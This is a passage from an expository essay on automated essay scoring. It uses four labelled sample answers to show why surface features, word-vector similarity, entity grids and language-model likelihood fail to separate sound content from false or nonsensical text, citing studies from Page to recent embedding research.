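# Structural coherence and sound content: why surface checks cannot tell a nonsense essay from a good one

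## What an essay grader has to judge

Automated essay scoring is the use of computer programs to mark essays. Ellis Page, an American educational researcher, began working on it at the University of Connecticut in December 1964 with a program called Project Essay Grade. The program graded about as consistently as a single human judge, but personal computers did not exist and students wrote in longhand, so Page put the project aside. By the time Education Week (1995) reported on the project, schools had computers and large examinations such as the Graduate Record Examination were adding essays. Such examinations typically use two human judges for every essay, so a program that could replace one of them was attractive.

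A person who marks an essay judges whether it keeps to its topic, whether each sentence follows from the one before, whether the vocabulary is good, and whether the essay is true, or at least meaningful. A program can make the first three judgements fairly well by counting. A *surface check* is a test of this kind. It uses features such as which words a text contains, how long they are, how often they recur and in what order, and does not judge whether the text is true or makes sense.

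### Four short answers

Suppose a teacher asks a class to explain what a metaphor is, using a line from *Romeo and Juliet*. Four answers come back.

> Passage A (sound): A metaphor describes one thing as another. "Juliet is the sun" is a metaphor, because Juliet is a person, not a star. The line means that Romeo's world turns around her.

> Passage B (shuffled): The line tells us that Romeo's world turns around her. A metaphor describes one thing as another. "Juliet is the sun" is a metaphor, because Juliet is a person and not a star.

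> Passage C (false): A metaphor describes one thing as another. "Juliet is the sun" is a metaphor, because Juliet is a star and not a person. The line tells us that Romeo's world turns around her.

> Passage D (nonsense): Metaphor will always be a part of Juliet. The sun is a metaphor, because a person lies in the realm of the world. The line turns around the star.

Passage A is a decent school answer. Reimer and Camp, in *Metaphor*, define the term in nearly the same way, as a figure of speech that represents one thing as something else, and use the same line as an example. The last sentence of A is also a fair reading, since the philosopher Elisabeth Camp takes Romeo to be claiming, among other things, that Juliet is worthy of worship.

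B refers to "the line" and "her" before introducing either the line or the woman, so a reader has to reach the end and then go back. But everything in B is still true, and an arrow in the margin would fix the order.

C reads as smoothly as A, but the reason it gives after "because" contradicts its claim. The sun is a star, so if Juliet were a star as well, calling her the sun would be a literal statement about what sort of object she is, and probably a mistaken one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphor* describes metaphor as figurative as opposed to literal use of words, so the student has given a reason for the line *not* being a metaphor. A teacher who knew only English grammar would miss this, because noticing it requires knowing what a metaphor is, that the sun is a star, and that Juliet is a girl in a play.

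D uses the right words for the question and has a "because" where an explanation should go, but it has no content to mark. It is hard even to call it false, since nobody could say what would make "the line turns around the star" true. Its phrasing imitates the computer-generated essays that later won high marks from real scoring engines (programs that mark essays).

A, B and C contain the same 33 words, in sentences of 7, 16 and 10 words. C is A with two nouns swapped.

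### The argument in outline

The case against grading essays by surface checks alone has three premises.

1. A program can compute a text's topic and order from its surface, at least well enough to be useful.
2. Texts with the same surface features can differ in worth.
3. Telling such texts apart takes knowledge of the subject.

It follows that a grader made only of surface checks cannot judge what an essay says, however many checks it contains.

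Passages A and C matter most here. If a mark depends only on a list of word counts, two texts with the same counts get the same mark, however each count is weighted.

Checking word order as well would not solve the problem. A program that records word order can distinguish "a person and not a star" from "a star and not a person", but it cannot judge from this that C is wrong. Both phrases are good English, and "Sirius is a star and not a person" is a good sentence. C is wrong because of a fact about Juliet and a fact about how metaphors work. A program could perhaps learn such facts from the statistics of a great many other texts, but it would then have something that serves as knowledge of the subject, and would no longer be making a surface check in the sense above. This outline omits the general proof and the objections to it.

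### Construct and proxy

Testing specialists call the quality that examiners want to measure the *construct*. A *proxy* is a measurable feature that stands in for it. Page called these the "trin" and the "prox". *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) quotes his 1966 definition, in which a trin is the intrinsic variable "of real interest to us" and a prox is a variable that one hopes will approximate it. His example was diction. Computers of the time could not measure whether a word was apt in its context, but they could count the words that were not on a list of common words, and a student with better diction will probably use more of those.

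A year later, Page described how this worked in practice in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. At least four teachers judged each of 272 essays by American high-school students. Typists punched the essays onto cards, and a program computed thirty proxes for each. Page then used multiple regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights for the proxes that best predicted the teachers' judgements.

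The proxes are simple surface features, such as commas, dashes, apostrophes, prepositions and whether the essay has a title. The best single predictors of the teachers' judgements were the spread of word lengths, which correlated with them at .53, and average word length, at .51, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Essay length correlated at .32, and all thirty proxes together at .71. Page then had the program grade 138 essays using weights derived from 138 others. He compared its grades with those of four human judges in a table headed "Which One is the Computer?", which labels the five only by letter. The correlations between any two of the five range from .44 to .61, and Page considered them indistinguishable for practical purposes.

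Page also had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits, one of which was "ideas or content". The same thirty proxes predicted the content ratings with a correlation of .72, higher than the .62 for organization. This is surprising because the proxes measure features such as commas and long words, and none of them measures ideas.

The likely answer is that students who have better ideas also tend to know more words and write more. That pattern holds across students writing in good faith, but it need not hold for any particular text. Perelman compares it to a house with a library. Three walls of books make it likely that the owner is well read, but people can also buy books by the shelf-foot. The four passages show that the pattern can fail even when the writer isn't dishonest. Page's thirty measures are identical for A, B and C, so his regression would have given the sound answer,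 the shuffled one and the false one the same grade. Page acknowledged part of this when he wrote that his programs had "largely ignored order and sequence".

### Cohesion, coherence and content

Later programs did take account of order and the links between sentences, so it is important to be clear about what such links are evidence of.

*Cohesion* is the visible linking of sentences by repeated or related words, pronouns and connectives such as "because". Crossley and McNamara (2010), in *Cohesion, Coherence, and Expert Evaluations of Writing Proficiency*, put it in the text, as explicit cues, and put coherence in the reader, as the understanding that he or she derives. That understanding depends partly on what the reader already knows. Coherence in this wide sense takes in nearly everything, including whether the text makes sense, so a narrower notion is useful. *Structural coherence* is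 how well the parts of a text hang together in topic and order. *Content* is short for information integrity, meaning here whether a text's claims are true and its ideas are related in the way the text presents them. (Policy documents use "information integrity" for the fight against disinformation, which is a different subject.)

In these terms, A and C have the same structural coherence, but only A has sound content. B has the same content as A but less structure. D has cohesion, because the words "metaphor", "sun" and "star" connect its sentences, but it has no content.

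Researchers have long distinguished cohesion from coherence. Carrell (1982), in *Cohesion Is Not Coherence*, criticized the use of cohesion as a measure of coherence. A year earlier, Tierney and Mosenthal (1981) tested that measure in *The Cohesion Concept's Relationship to the Coherence of Text*. They had twelve students in their last year of school write essays on Nathaniel Hawthorne from supplied outlines, so that the students all had much the same material. The researchers counted the cohesive ties of each type, and three college teachers ranked the essays for coherence. The counts were unrelated to the rankings. The sample was very small, and the explanation is more useful than the statistics. Tierney and Mosenthal take it from the linguists Morgan and Sellner, who give the example of a biography of Churchill. In a coherent biography, "Churchill", "he" and "his" will recur because the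 book is about him. Repeating words does not by itself make a text coherent, as D shows.

Crossley and McNamara used more essays, 184 of them by American undergraduates, and two expert raters. Rated coherence correlated strongly with the overall mark (.80). But most of the computed cohesion measures that were related to rated coherence correlated negatively with it, including the use of words that refer back to earlier sentences (−.35) and the overlap of content words (−.19). They suggest that expert readers know enough to bridge the gaps in a text themselves, and may follow it better when they do.

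In a later experiment, *Say more and be more coherent* (Crossley and McNamara, 2016) compared original essays with versions revised to improve cohesion. Experts rated the revised versions as more coherent, so the earlier result should not be taken to mean that links do harm. The two results are consistent if cohesive links help a given essay but stronger writers tend to use fewer of them. This is a problem for a scoring engine, because it compares essays by different writers rather than versions of the same essay with and without links.

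### Where human markers draw the line

Human markers also have trouble with these categories, particularly with separating coherence from content. Sokolov (2022), in *The Challenge of Assessing Content and Coherence in Writing*, asks where an irrelevant paragraph should lose marks. It could lose them under coherence because it breaks the reader's train of thought, or under content because it does not help answer the question. Published scales differ on which to use, and examiners also try not to deduct marks twice for the same weakness.

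The same uncertainty affects passage C. Sokolov reproduces a list of "coherence breaks" by the linguist Eleanor Wikborg, which includes "an illogical, contradictory or untrue proposition" along with the irrelevant paragraph and the drift of topic. C is incoherent by that list. When Sokolov asked 46 secondary-school teachers in Slovenia where the criterion "no logical fallacies" belongs, 19 chose content and 27 chose coherence. The sample is small and she does not claim that it represents anyone else, but these teachers used such criteria in their regular marking.

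Large international tests have not solved the problem either. IELTS's *Writing Band Descriptors* (2023) are the public marking scale of a widely used test of English, with bands from 0 to 9. For the essay task, irrelevant detail appears at Band 5 under "Task Response", the heading closest to content. At Band 2, the "Coherence & Cohesion" column includes "the entire response may be off-topic", while the Task Response column describes content "barely related to the prompt". An essay on the wrong subject therefore loses marks under both headings. The Task Response column for essays does not mention truth. That is reasonable in a test of English, but an examiner who wanted to mark C down would have to cite inadequate support or something similar.

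Examiners notice the difficulty. In a review of its own scales, IELTS (2023) reported a 2019 survey of 436 examiners, conducted before the latest rewording of the scales. Only 65% felt confident judging the relevance of main ideas, and the same share felt confident judging an essay's "sense of coherence".

The word "coherence" can mean one thing in a rubric (the written list of what earns marks) and another in grading software. A teacher who gives a high mark for coherence may have checked that the reasons support the conclusions, while a program may have measured only whether neighbouring sentences share vocabulary.

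### Surface checks and machines

The argument above supports the claim that surface checks cannot grade content, but not the broader claim that machines cannot.

Perelman, who has done more than most people to expose the weaknesses of essay-scoring software, moves between a claim about one program and a claim about machines in general. He writes that "meaning is irrelevant" to the way e-rater, the Educational Testing Service's scoring engine, assesses vocabulary. One can check this by looking at the features e-rater uses. Later in the same article, he writes that the key issue is "that machines do not understand meaning", which is too general for any study of e-rater's word counts to establish.

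From the start, Page divided essay grading into content and style, and separately into "rating simulation", which uses any method that works to reproduce the marks people give, and "master analysis", which would assess the real qualities of the essay. His early programs simulated ratings of style. For content, he sketched a different machine that would parse each sentence, work out what the pronouns refer to, break the essay into elementary propositions and record how these are related, including causal relations. After allowing for synonyms, it would count how many propositions and relations agreed with those in an expert's "master essay".

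If this imaginary machine uses passage A as its master essay, B matches on every proposition, provided the program can work out who "her" is. C has "Juliet is a star" where the master has "Juliet is a person", and the reason after "because" also fails to match. The machine therefore ranks B above C, as a teacher would and as the thirty proxes could not. This ranking still depends on knowledge of the subject, which the program gets from a master essay written by a person who understands metaphor.

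Nobody could build this system in 1967. Page admitted that four of its most important routines were "far from perfected" in any existing program. Large language models can now do much of the parsing and matching he had in mind, and they also contain a good deal of knowledge, so researchers can now test how well a machine grades content.

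## Checking that a text stays on its topic

An essay on whaling can be well written and still deserve no marks if the question was about metaphors. Page's early program could not penalize such an essay because it did not compare essays with the question. Later programs compare the two by the words they share. The same method, applied to successive parts of an essay, can detect *topic drift*, a text's gradual or sudden move away from its assigned or opening subject.

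### Turning a text into numbers

The program first counts how often each word occurs in the text. It usually skips the words on a *stop list*, such as "the" and "of", which occur in texts on every subject. The result is a *vector*, a list with one number for each word in the vocabulary. Most of the numbers are 0, since any one text uses only a small part of the vocabulary. The vector does not record the order of the words.

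Some words are better clues to a topic than others. "Metaphor" is rare in general English, so finding it in an essay is good evidence of the essay's subject, while finding "world" is evidence of very little. Programs therefore often replace the counts with weights called *tf-idf*, for "term frequency, inverse document frequency". There are several versions. Higgins, Burstein and Attali (2006), in *Identifying off-topic student essays without topic-specific training data*, used this one:

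weight = (1 + log tf) × log(D / df)

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the text, D is the number of documents in a large reference collection, and df is the number of those documents that contain the word. Suppose the collection has 10,000 documents, and "metaphor" appears in 10 of them and "world" in 2,000. If a passage uses "metaphor" twice and "world" once, then with natural logarithms "metaphor" has a weight of 11.7 and "world" a weight of 1.6.

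To compare two texts, the program takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(a, b) = Σ(aₜ × bₜ) / (√Σaₜ² × √Σbₜ²)

Here aₜ and bₜ are the weights of word t in the two texts, and the sums run over all words. Only words that occur in both texts add to the numerator. The denominator corrects for length, so a long essay does not score higher just for being long. This *cosine similarity* is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

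### The four passages compared

Suppose the teacher's question is "Explain what a metaphor is, using a line from *Romeo and Juliet*", and the stop list covers grammatical words and a few other common ones, such as "one", "thing", "always", "using", "means" and "tells". Removing the listed words leaves five words of the question: "explain", "metaphor", "line", "Romeo" and "Juliet". It leaves the same ten words in each of passages A, B and C: "metaphor" and "Juliet", which occur twice, and "describes", "sun", "person", "star", "line", "Romeo", "world" and "turns", which occur once.

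With plain counts as weights, the top of the fraction is 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the bottom is √5 × √16, or about 8.94.

| Passage | Cosine with the question | Cosine with passage A |
|---|---|---|
| A (sound) | 0.67 | 1 |
| B (shuffled) | 0.67 | 1 |
| C (false) | 0.67 | 1 |
| D (nonsense) | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Tf-idf weights would change the 0.67, but by the same amount for A, B and C.

D scores lower because it leaves out Romeo and names Juliet only once, but it still counts as on topic. If the teacher had also set the question "Explain why the sun is a star", D's cosine with that question would be only 0.31, so a program choosing between the two would match D to the right question.

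### Latent semantic analysis

Matching exact words fails when two texts discuss the same thing in different words. *Latent semantic analysis*, a method from search technology, avoids this problem. *Latent semantic analysis for text-based research* (Foltz, 1996) describes the steps. The program counts how often each word occurs in each of a large number of documents, and stores the counts in a table with a row for each word and a column for each document. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique of linear algebra, to approximate the table with typically 100 to 300 dimensions in place of thousands of words. Each word gets a vector in this smaller space, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors.

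Foltz's example comes from texts about the Panama Canal. In one sentence the U.S.S. *Nashville* arrives in Colon harbor, and in another a warship is in Colon harbor. Since "Nashville" and "warship" both occur near "Colon" and "harbor", their vectors become similar, although nobody has given the program the information that the *Nashville* was a warship.

This looks a little like knowledge, and *An Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis* (1998), written by the method's developers, claims that it "accurately estimates passage coherence" as well as the quality and quantity of the knowledge in an essay. But the program computes a passage's vector by adding up the vectors of its words, and word order doesn't change the sum. Passages A, B and C therefore still have a cosine of exactly 1 with each other.

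### Finding where the topic changes

A program can also compare the parts of a text with each other. Foltz, Kintsch and Landauer (1998), in *The Measurement of Textual Coherence with Latent Semantic Analysis*, measured coherence by taking the cosine between each segment and the next. Foltz reports results for a text on heart disease that other researchers had rewritten in four versions, with weaker or stronger links between sentences and between sections. The mean cosine between neighbouring sentences rose from 0.177 in the version with the weakest links to 0.242 in the one with the strongest. The mean cosine also predicted how well readers understood each version (r² = 0.853), while simple word overlap did not. Because this correlation is based on only four versions of one text, it gives little reason to expect the measure to rank essays by different writers.

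Foltz adds that the topic tends to shift where the cosine between neighbours is very low. Hearst (1997), in *TextTiling*, built an algorithm on the same idea, using exact words:

1. Cut the text into units of 20 words.
2. At each gap between units, compute the cosine between the ten units before it and the ten units after it.
3. Plot these scores along the text and smooth the curve slightly.
4. Measure the depth of each valley, which is the drop from the peak on its left plus the drop from the peak on its right.
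5. Mark a topic boundary at the paragraph break nearest to each valley that is deep enough, with a cutoff based on the mean and standard deviation of the depths in that text.

Hearst at first used tf-idf weights but got more robust results from plain word counts. She tested the algorithm on 12 magazine articles in which seven readers had marked the paragraph breaks where the topic changed. She counted a topic boundary as real if at least three readers had marked it. On the stricter of two settings, 71% of the boundaries that the program marked were real, and it found 59% of the real ones. The readers did better, averaging 83% and 71%, while random guessing gave about 50% for both.

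Hearst's method does better at finding where unrelated texts have been joined, which is closer to the case of a student who pastes in a page from somewhere else. When Hearst joined 44 newspaper articles end to end, eight of the ten strongest boundaries the method found were within three sentences of a real join. But the default settings compare 200 words with the next 200, so a school essay would need smaller blocks, which make the scores noisier.

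Sentence-by-sentence comparison does not separate the four passages either. In A and C, the first two sentences share "metaphor" and have a cosine of 0.25, while the last two share no counted words and have a cosine of 0. The cosines are 0 and 0.25 in B, and 0.24 and 0 in D. Passage A has a zero because its last sentence refers to Juliet as "her", which is on the stop list and so is not counted.

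The cosine between two sentences is the same in either order. Reversing the order of the sentences in an essay therefore doesn't change the average, because every sentence keeps its neighbours.

### Essays on the wrong question

The best use of these methods is to catch an essay that answers some other question. The Educational Testing Service runs Criterion, an online program that marks school essays and gives feedback on them. By 2006 Criterion had an off-topic check that needed 200 to 300 human-marked essays for each question. But teachers could write their own questions, and a new question has no marked essays, so Higgins and colleagues looked for a check that needs only the text of the questions.

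A fixed similarity cutoff did not work, because sincere essays vary a great deal in how similar they are to their own question, and all test essays share words like "agree" and "opinion". The researchers' program instead ranks 35 questions, the essay's own and 34 others, by their cosine similarity to the essay. It accepts the essay if its own question is among the top ten.

The researchers tested the program on 8,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, written in answer to 36 questions. All were honest answers, so they created off-topic examples by pairing essays with other questions from the set. The program, which used no marked essays, wrongly flagged 6.8% of the on-topic essays and missed 22.9% of the off-topic ones. The better of two methods that used marked essays wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 28.2%.

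The miss rate is largely due to the generous cutoff. By chance alone, a wrong question would rank in the top ten of the 35 about 29% of the time. The researchers accepted this because they thought it worse to tell a student wrongly that an essay is off topic than to let an off-topic essay through. They also suggested asking the student to confirm that it is the right essay, rather than rejecting it outright. That seems the right way to use such a check, since the student can then clear up a false alarm in a few seconds.

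The most common off-topic essays on Criterion come from bored or hostile students. One student, writing to "Dear Computer!", politely explained that they did not have to do this part of the test. Others copy out the question, which the cosine makes look on topic because the copy matches the question almost perfectly. To catch such essays, the researchers trained a separate classifier that also used the essay's length, the variety of its words, the share of its words that do not come from the question, and words such as "hello" and "thanks". It wrongly flagged 3.0% of honest essays and missed 25.7% of those written in bad faith.

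### Topic, sentence by sentence

An essay can be on topic as a whole and still contain many sentences that do not help to answer the question. Two years earlier, Higgins, Burstein and colleagues, in *Evaluating Multiple Aspects of Coherence in Student Essays*, tried to find such sentences. They split coherence into four dimensions:

- whether a sentence relates to the question
- whether it relates to the essay's thesis, or to the main idea it supports
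- whether it relates to another sentence in the same part of the essay
- whether it is free of serious errors in grammar, usage and mechanics

None of the four dimensions concerns truth. Two judges labelled the sentences of 989 essays and agreed almost perfectly, so the task was clear. The program used random indexing, a relative of latent semantic analysis. On the first dimension, relatedness to the question, it labelled 74.0% of sentences correctly, but labelling every sentence relevant would have achieved 67.5%. The program found only 41% of the sentences that the judges had marked as unrelated to the question, and 22% of those unrelated to the thesis. The researchers could not model the third dimension because the judges had marked 98.1% of sentences as related to something nearby.

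A sample essay from Higgins and colleagues shows why this is hard to check. The question is how far images of beauty in magazines and on television are beneficial or harmful. The student writes about people who care about their looks and are unhappy with them, which is the right subject area, but hardly mentions the images. The researchers point out that the vocabulary of such a sentence doesn't reveal that it fails to address the question.

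### Good essays that look off topic

Here is another answer to the question about metaphor.

> A map of the London Underground gets the distances wrong, but passengers find their way with it. Similarly, calling a girl the sun is untrue, but it shows how a young man's life is arranged.

This is arguably a better explanation than passage A, because it deals with how an untrue sentence can be informative. But after the stop list is applied, it shares no words with the question, so its cosine is 0. A geography question that mentions maps would rank above the question the passage answers, and the program would flag the passage. A longer essay would probably include "metaphor" or "Juliet", so a score of 0 should be rare. But a student who argues by analogy always brings in words from a second subject, and those words lower the score.

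Drift measures have the same problem, and the evidence for it is better. In *Using latent semantic analysis to measure coherence in essays*, Bestgen, Lories and Thewissen (2010) studied 223 argumentative essays by French-, German- and Spanish-speaking learners of English. Two professional examiners graded the essays for coherence and cohesion, and a program computed the mean cosine between neighbouring segments. The correlation was negative at every segment length tried, from −0.25 to −0.36, so essays that the program rated as more coherent tended to get lower grades from the examiners.

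One of the essays, on the theme "Crime does not pay", keeps repeating "crimes", "penalties" and "punished", and has a mean cosine of 0.36 and the lowest grade on the scale. Another, on British attitudes to nudity, moves from Genesis to a BBC interview to a welcome talk at the university in Aberystwyth, where new students received condoms. It has a mean cosine of 0.06 and the top grade. Bestgen and colleagues think that weaker writers repeat themselves partly because they lack other words, while stronger writers can change the subject and come back. Variety of vocabulary accounts for much, but not all, of the negative correlation. The correlation fits Crossley and McNamara's finding that essays with more overlap of content words were rated less coherent.

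Hearst's algorithm also did badly on one of her 12 articles, a chatty piece on office politics made up of anecdotes about different people. The best clues to the switches between anecdotes were "he" and "she", which the stop list had removed.

### The Intelligent Essay Assessor

A few companies went further and sold latent semantic analysis as a way to grade an essay's content. Foltz describes an experiment that gives this idea some support. In it, 24 college students wrote on whether the United States was justified in intervening in Panama, and the program scored each essay by how closely its sentences matched ten that an expert had chosen as important. The program's scores correlated with those of four graders at .24 to .63, while the graders correlated with each other at .37 to .77. As with Page's proxes, this shows that the measure works to some extent among students who are trying to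 answer the question.

Knowledge Analysis Technologies claimed that its Intelligent Essay Assessor measured "factual knowledge" rather than superficial features such as word counts. In 2001 Tim McGee, who ran a college writing program, tested this claim on the company's public demonstration page. He altered three of the company's sample essays and resubmitted them, as he describes in *Taking a Spin on the Intelligent Essay Assessor*.

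| Essay | What McGee changed | Original scores | Scores after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heart and circulation (scale of 1 to 5) | Reversed the order of all 13 sentences | Overall 4, content 4, style 3, mechanics 3 | No change |
| The Great Depression (top score 5) | Inverted facts in all 24 sentences | Overall 5, content 5, style 4, mechanics 4 | No change |
| Types of aphasia (10-point scale) | Turned it into gibberish, keeping much of the vocabulary | Overall 7, content 7, mechanics 6 | Overall 7, content 6, mechanics 7 |

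These alterations closely match passages B, C and D. In the history essay, Roosevelt became a radical who promoted rising tariffs, and the stock market crashed in 1938. In the aphasia essay, the writer proposes to "fasten his angular gyrus to his occipital lobe". The program lowered the content score by one point and raised the mechanics score by one, although McGee had mangled the grammar. When he tried again four years later, the scores were the same.

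Most of this follows from how the method sums word vectors. Reversing the sentences does not change the sum, and replacing "expand" with "diminish" changes it only slightly because people use the two words in similar contexts.

Three essays are a small sample. McGee also reports that staff of the Educational Testing Service, which sells a rival program, considered a test fair only if students might submit such essays. That objection is reasonable for the gibberish but much weaker for the history essay, because students do get causes and dates the wrong way round, and a program said to measure factual knowledge should detect such errors.

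Zupanc's doctoral dissertation at the University of Ljubljana, *Semantics-based automated essay evaluation*, found the same weakness across the field. Most systems measured syntax and the similarity between texts, and only two partly checked whether an essay's statements were consistent.

### What embedding models changed

Programs now usually get their vectors from *embedding models*, neural networks that turn a whole sentence or passage into a vector. These networks take word order into account, so passages A and C no longer get identical vectors. They also handle synonyms and paraphrase much better than latent semantic analysis, so they are better at recognizing an essay that discusses its topic in unusual words.

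According to *Adversarial Topic-aware Prompt-tuning for Cross-topic Automated Essay Scoring* (2025), scoring engines used on new questions mostly learn what good essays on all topics have in common. They often miss what is specific to a topic, which limits how well they can assess whether an essay stays on it.

Cosine similarity between embeddings is a poor test of whether two texts agree. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gives a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gives 0.98. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) similarly found that the negated version of a reference answer, the correct answer a grader uses for comparison, remained very close to the original. *Semantic Adapter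 for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls this problem "negation blindness".

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) compared two ways of changing a text: a small edit that reverses its meaning, and a complete rewording that preserves it. The reversal moved the embedding less than the rewording in all 180 comparisons. But the reversals kept most of the original words, while the rewordings kept very few. When both kept a similar share of the original words, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The embeddings do reflect the change of meaning, but a change of wording has a much larger effect on cosine similarity.

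This matters for a grader that compares answers with a model answer and passes those that score above a cutoff. If passage A is the model answer, passage C will probably score higher than a correct answer in a student's own words.

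## Checking that sentences follow one another

To check that sentences follow one another, a program needs a record of what each sentence mentions and when. Cosine similarity doesn't provide this, so it cannot show whether a text introduces a person before referring to her as "she". The best-known record of this kind is the *entity grid*, which Barzilay and Lapata (2008) introduced in *Modeling Local Coherence*.

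### The entity grid

The method rests on linguistic theories in which a coherent text keeps its main characters in view. An article about Microsoft's antitrust trial will mention Microsoft in most sentences, often as the subject, while many other things come up once and disappear. The program looks for this pattern as follows:

1. It makes a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each *entity*, meaning a person or thing that the text mentions. "Microsoft Corp." and "the company" share a column if they refer to the same firm.
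2. It fills each cell with the entity's grammatical role in that sentence: S for subject, O for object, X for any other role, and a dash if the sentence doesn't mention the entity.
3. It reads down each column and counts the *transitions*, such as an S followed by an O.
4. It divides each count by the total number of transitions. These proportions are the features of the text.

A learning algorithm then compares pairs of texts, one more coherent than the other, and finds a weight for each type of transition so that the more coherent text usually gets the higher weighted sum.

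Here is the grid for passage A, worked out by hand. Nouns after "is" count as objects, as they do in Barzilay and Lapata's example, and "her" counts as Juliet.

| Sentence | metaphor | thing | Juliet | sun | person | star | line | Romeo | world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | O | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | O | – | S | O | O | O | – | – | – |
| 3 | – | – | X | – | – | – | S | X | S |

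Passage C exchanges "person" and "star". Both nouns come after "is" in the second sentence and appear nowhere else, so both columns read "– O –" before and after the exchange, and the grid does not change at all. Passage B has the same sentences in a different order, so its columns do change. With nine entities and three sentences, each passage has 18 transitions of length two:

| Transition | A (sound) and C (false) | B (shuffled) |
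|---|---|---|
| S then O | 1 | 1 |
| S then X | 1 | 0 |
| S then – | 0 | 2 |
| O then – | 5 | 1 |
| X then – | 0 | 2 |
| – then S | 3 | 2 |
| – then O | 3 | 4 |
| – then X | 1 | 0 |
| – then – | 4 | 6 |

The share of "O then –" falls from 5/18 in A to 1/18 in B, because the sentence with most of the objects now comes last and nothing follows it. Whether B scores lower depends on the weights the program has learned, and three sentences are too few for a reliable score. But A and C get the same score whatever the weights are.

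Barzilay and Lapata describe their models as "in essence unlexicalized", which means that the features record the pattern of mentions and ignore which words fill it. So replacing every noun in passage A leaves the features as they were:

> A bicycle describes one spoon as another. "Norway is the soup" is a bicycle, because Norway is a brick, not a lamp. The ladder means that Denmark's cheese turns around her.

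This design suited their purpose because the program needs no store of facts and can in principle handle texts on any subject. But it also means the grid contains even less about a text's content than a count of each word would, since those counts would at least show that this passage is not about metaphor.

### The shuffle test

To train and test such a program, researchers need many pairs of texts in which one is known to be more coherent than the other. Barzilay and Lapata generated these pairs automatically by taking newspaper articles about earthquakes and official reports on aviation accidents, then randomly reordering the sentences of each up to 20 times. A program passes this *shuffle test* if it scores the original above the shuffled copy, which it would do 50% of the time by guessing.

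The full entity-grid model chose the original in 87.2% of the earthquake pairs and 90.4% of the accident pairs. Latent semantic analysis, the word-similarity method, scored 81.0% and 87.3%. The grid's lead was modest and depended on the kind of text. When the researchers trained the model on earthquakes and tested it on accidents, it chose correctly in only 67.0% of pairs, even though its features contain no vocabulary. Barzilay and Lapata think the pattern of mentions reflects the style of a genre as well as coherence.

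They also gave the program some help. The software that matches "her" to Juliet did little better than chance on shuffled text, so they ran it on the original text and shuffled the sentences afterwards. A scoring engine that received passage B from a student would not have the original.

Later programs kept improving on the test, but in *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021), Laban, Dai and colleagues argued that the improvement was misleading. They further trained RoBERTa, a neural language model far larger than the earlier systems, on shuffled and unshuffled articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. After less than ten minutes of this training, it got 97.8% of the test pairs right.

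Laban and colleagues doubt that ten minutes of training produced a good judge of coherence. A model can do well on the shuffle test by learning the marks that random shuffling leaves, such as a text that opens with "however" or uses a surname before the full name. These marks overlap with incoherence, but a student's badly organized essay may have none of them, since students do not write by shuffling sentences. The researchers did not isolate such marks in their own model, so this explanation is unconfirmed, but they cite earlier work in which better scores on the shuffle test did not bring better rankings of machine-written summaries. They propose using the test only on models that have never trained on shuffled text.

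### Likelihood as a score

A language model can take the test without such training, because it already assigns a probability to any text. The model reads from left to right and gives a probability to each word in light of the words before it. The *log-likelihood* of the text is the sum of the logarithms:

log P(text) = Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Here wᵢ is the i-th word. The program computes this sum for the original and for the shuffled copy, and labels the one with the lower value as shuffled. In passage B, for example, "her" comes before any mention of Juliet, so a model is likely to give it a lower probability there.

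The medium-sized version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, scored 91.2% on the newspaper articles without any training on shuffled text. The best earlier program trained on the task scored 93%. But the method was not stable. The smallest GPT-2 scored 47.2% on the same articles and the large one 73.2%, although both did much better on legal texts and Reddit posts.

Laban and colleagues then made the test harder by shuffling blocks of sentences instead of single sentences. They cut the texts off at 20 sentences, so shuffling blocks of five disturbs at most three of the 19 transitions between sentences. To detect the shuffling, a reader has to notice that the blocks are in the wrong order.

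| Sentences per block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, news | 97.5% | 94.5% | 93.0% | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-2, news | 95.3% | 91.4% | 89.5% | 87.4% | 85.3% |
| GPT-2, legal texts | 98.7% | 98.0% | 96.9% | 95.9% | 94.5% |
| GPT-2, Reddit | 89.5% | 76.9% | 66.1% | 59.1% | 53.8% |
| GPT-2, average | 94.5% | 88.8% | 84.2% | 80.8% | 77.9% |

People stayed near 95% but needed about 40% more time for the larger blocks. This suggests that GPT-2 relied mostly on the links between neighbouring sentences, while people followed the larger structure. The Reddit figure, which is barely above chance, is harder to interpret because the researchers tested people only on news, and some rambling personal stories may read about as well with their paragraphs rearranged.

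Unlike the entity grid, likelihood depends on the actual words. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after "because Juliet is a", a model gives "person" a probability of 1 in 50 and "star" a probability of 1 in 200. *Surprisal* is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, so "person" has a surprisal of 5.6 bits and "star" of 7.6. Passage C is then 2 bits more surprising than A at this point, because people who write about Juliet mostly describe a girl in a play. The model has learned something about the world from its training texts, and a large enough model can learn a lot.

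But the model could also favour C. The sentence has just mentioned the sun, which makes "star" more likely, and people often call a performer a star. Likelihood reflects both facts and habits of wording, and there is no general way to separate them in the final number. A sentence that is unusual or contains a rare name gets a low likelihood even if it is true, while a familiar falsehood can get a high one.

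### Shuffled essays and scoring engines

In the late 2010s, neural networks that read whole essays replaced hand-picked features in much of the research on essay scoring. In *Neural Automated Essay Scoring and Coherence Modeling for Adversarially Crafted Input*, Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe (2018) tested whether one of the best of these networks was sensitive to sentence order. From a public collection of 12,976 essays by American students in grades 7 to 10, they picked those with high marks and made ten copies of each with their sentences in shuffled order.

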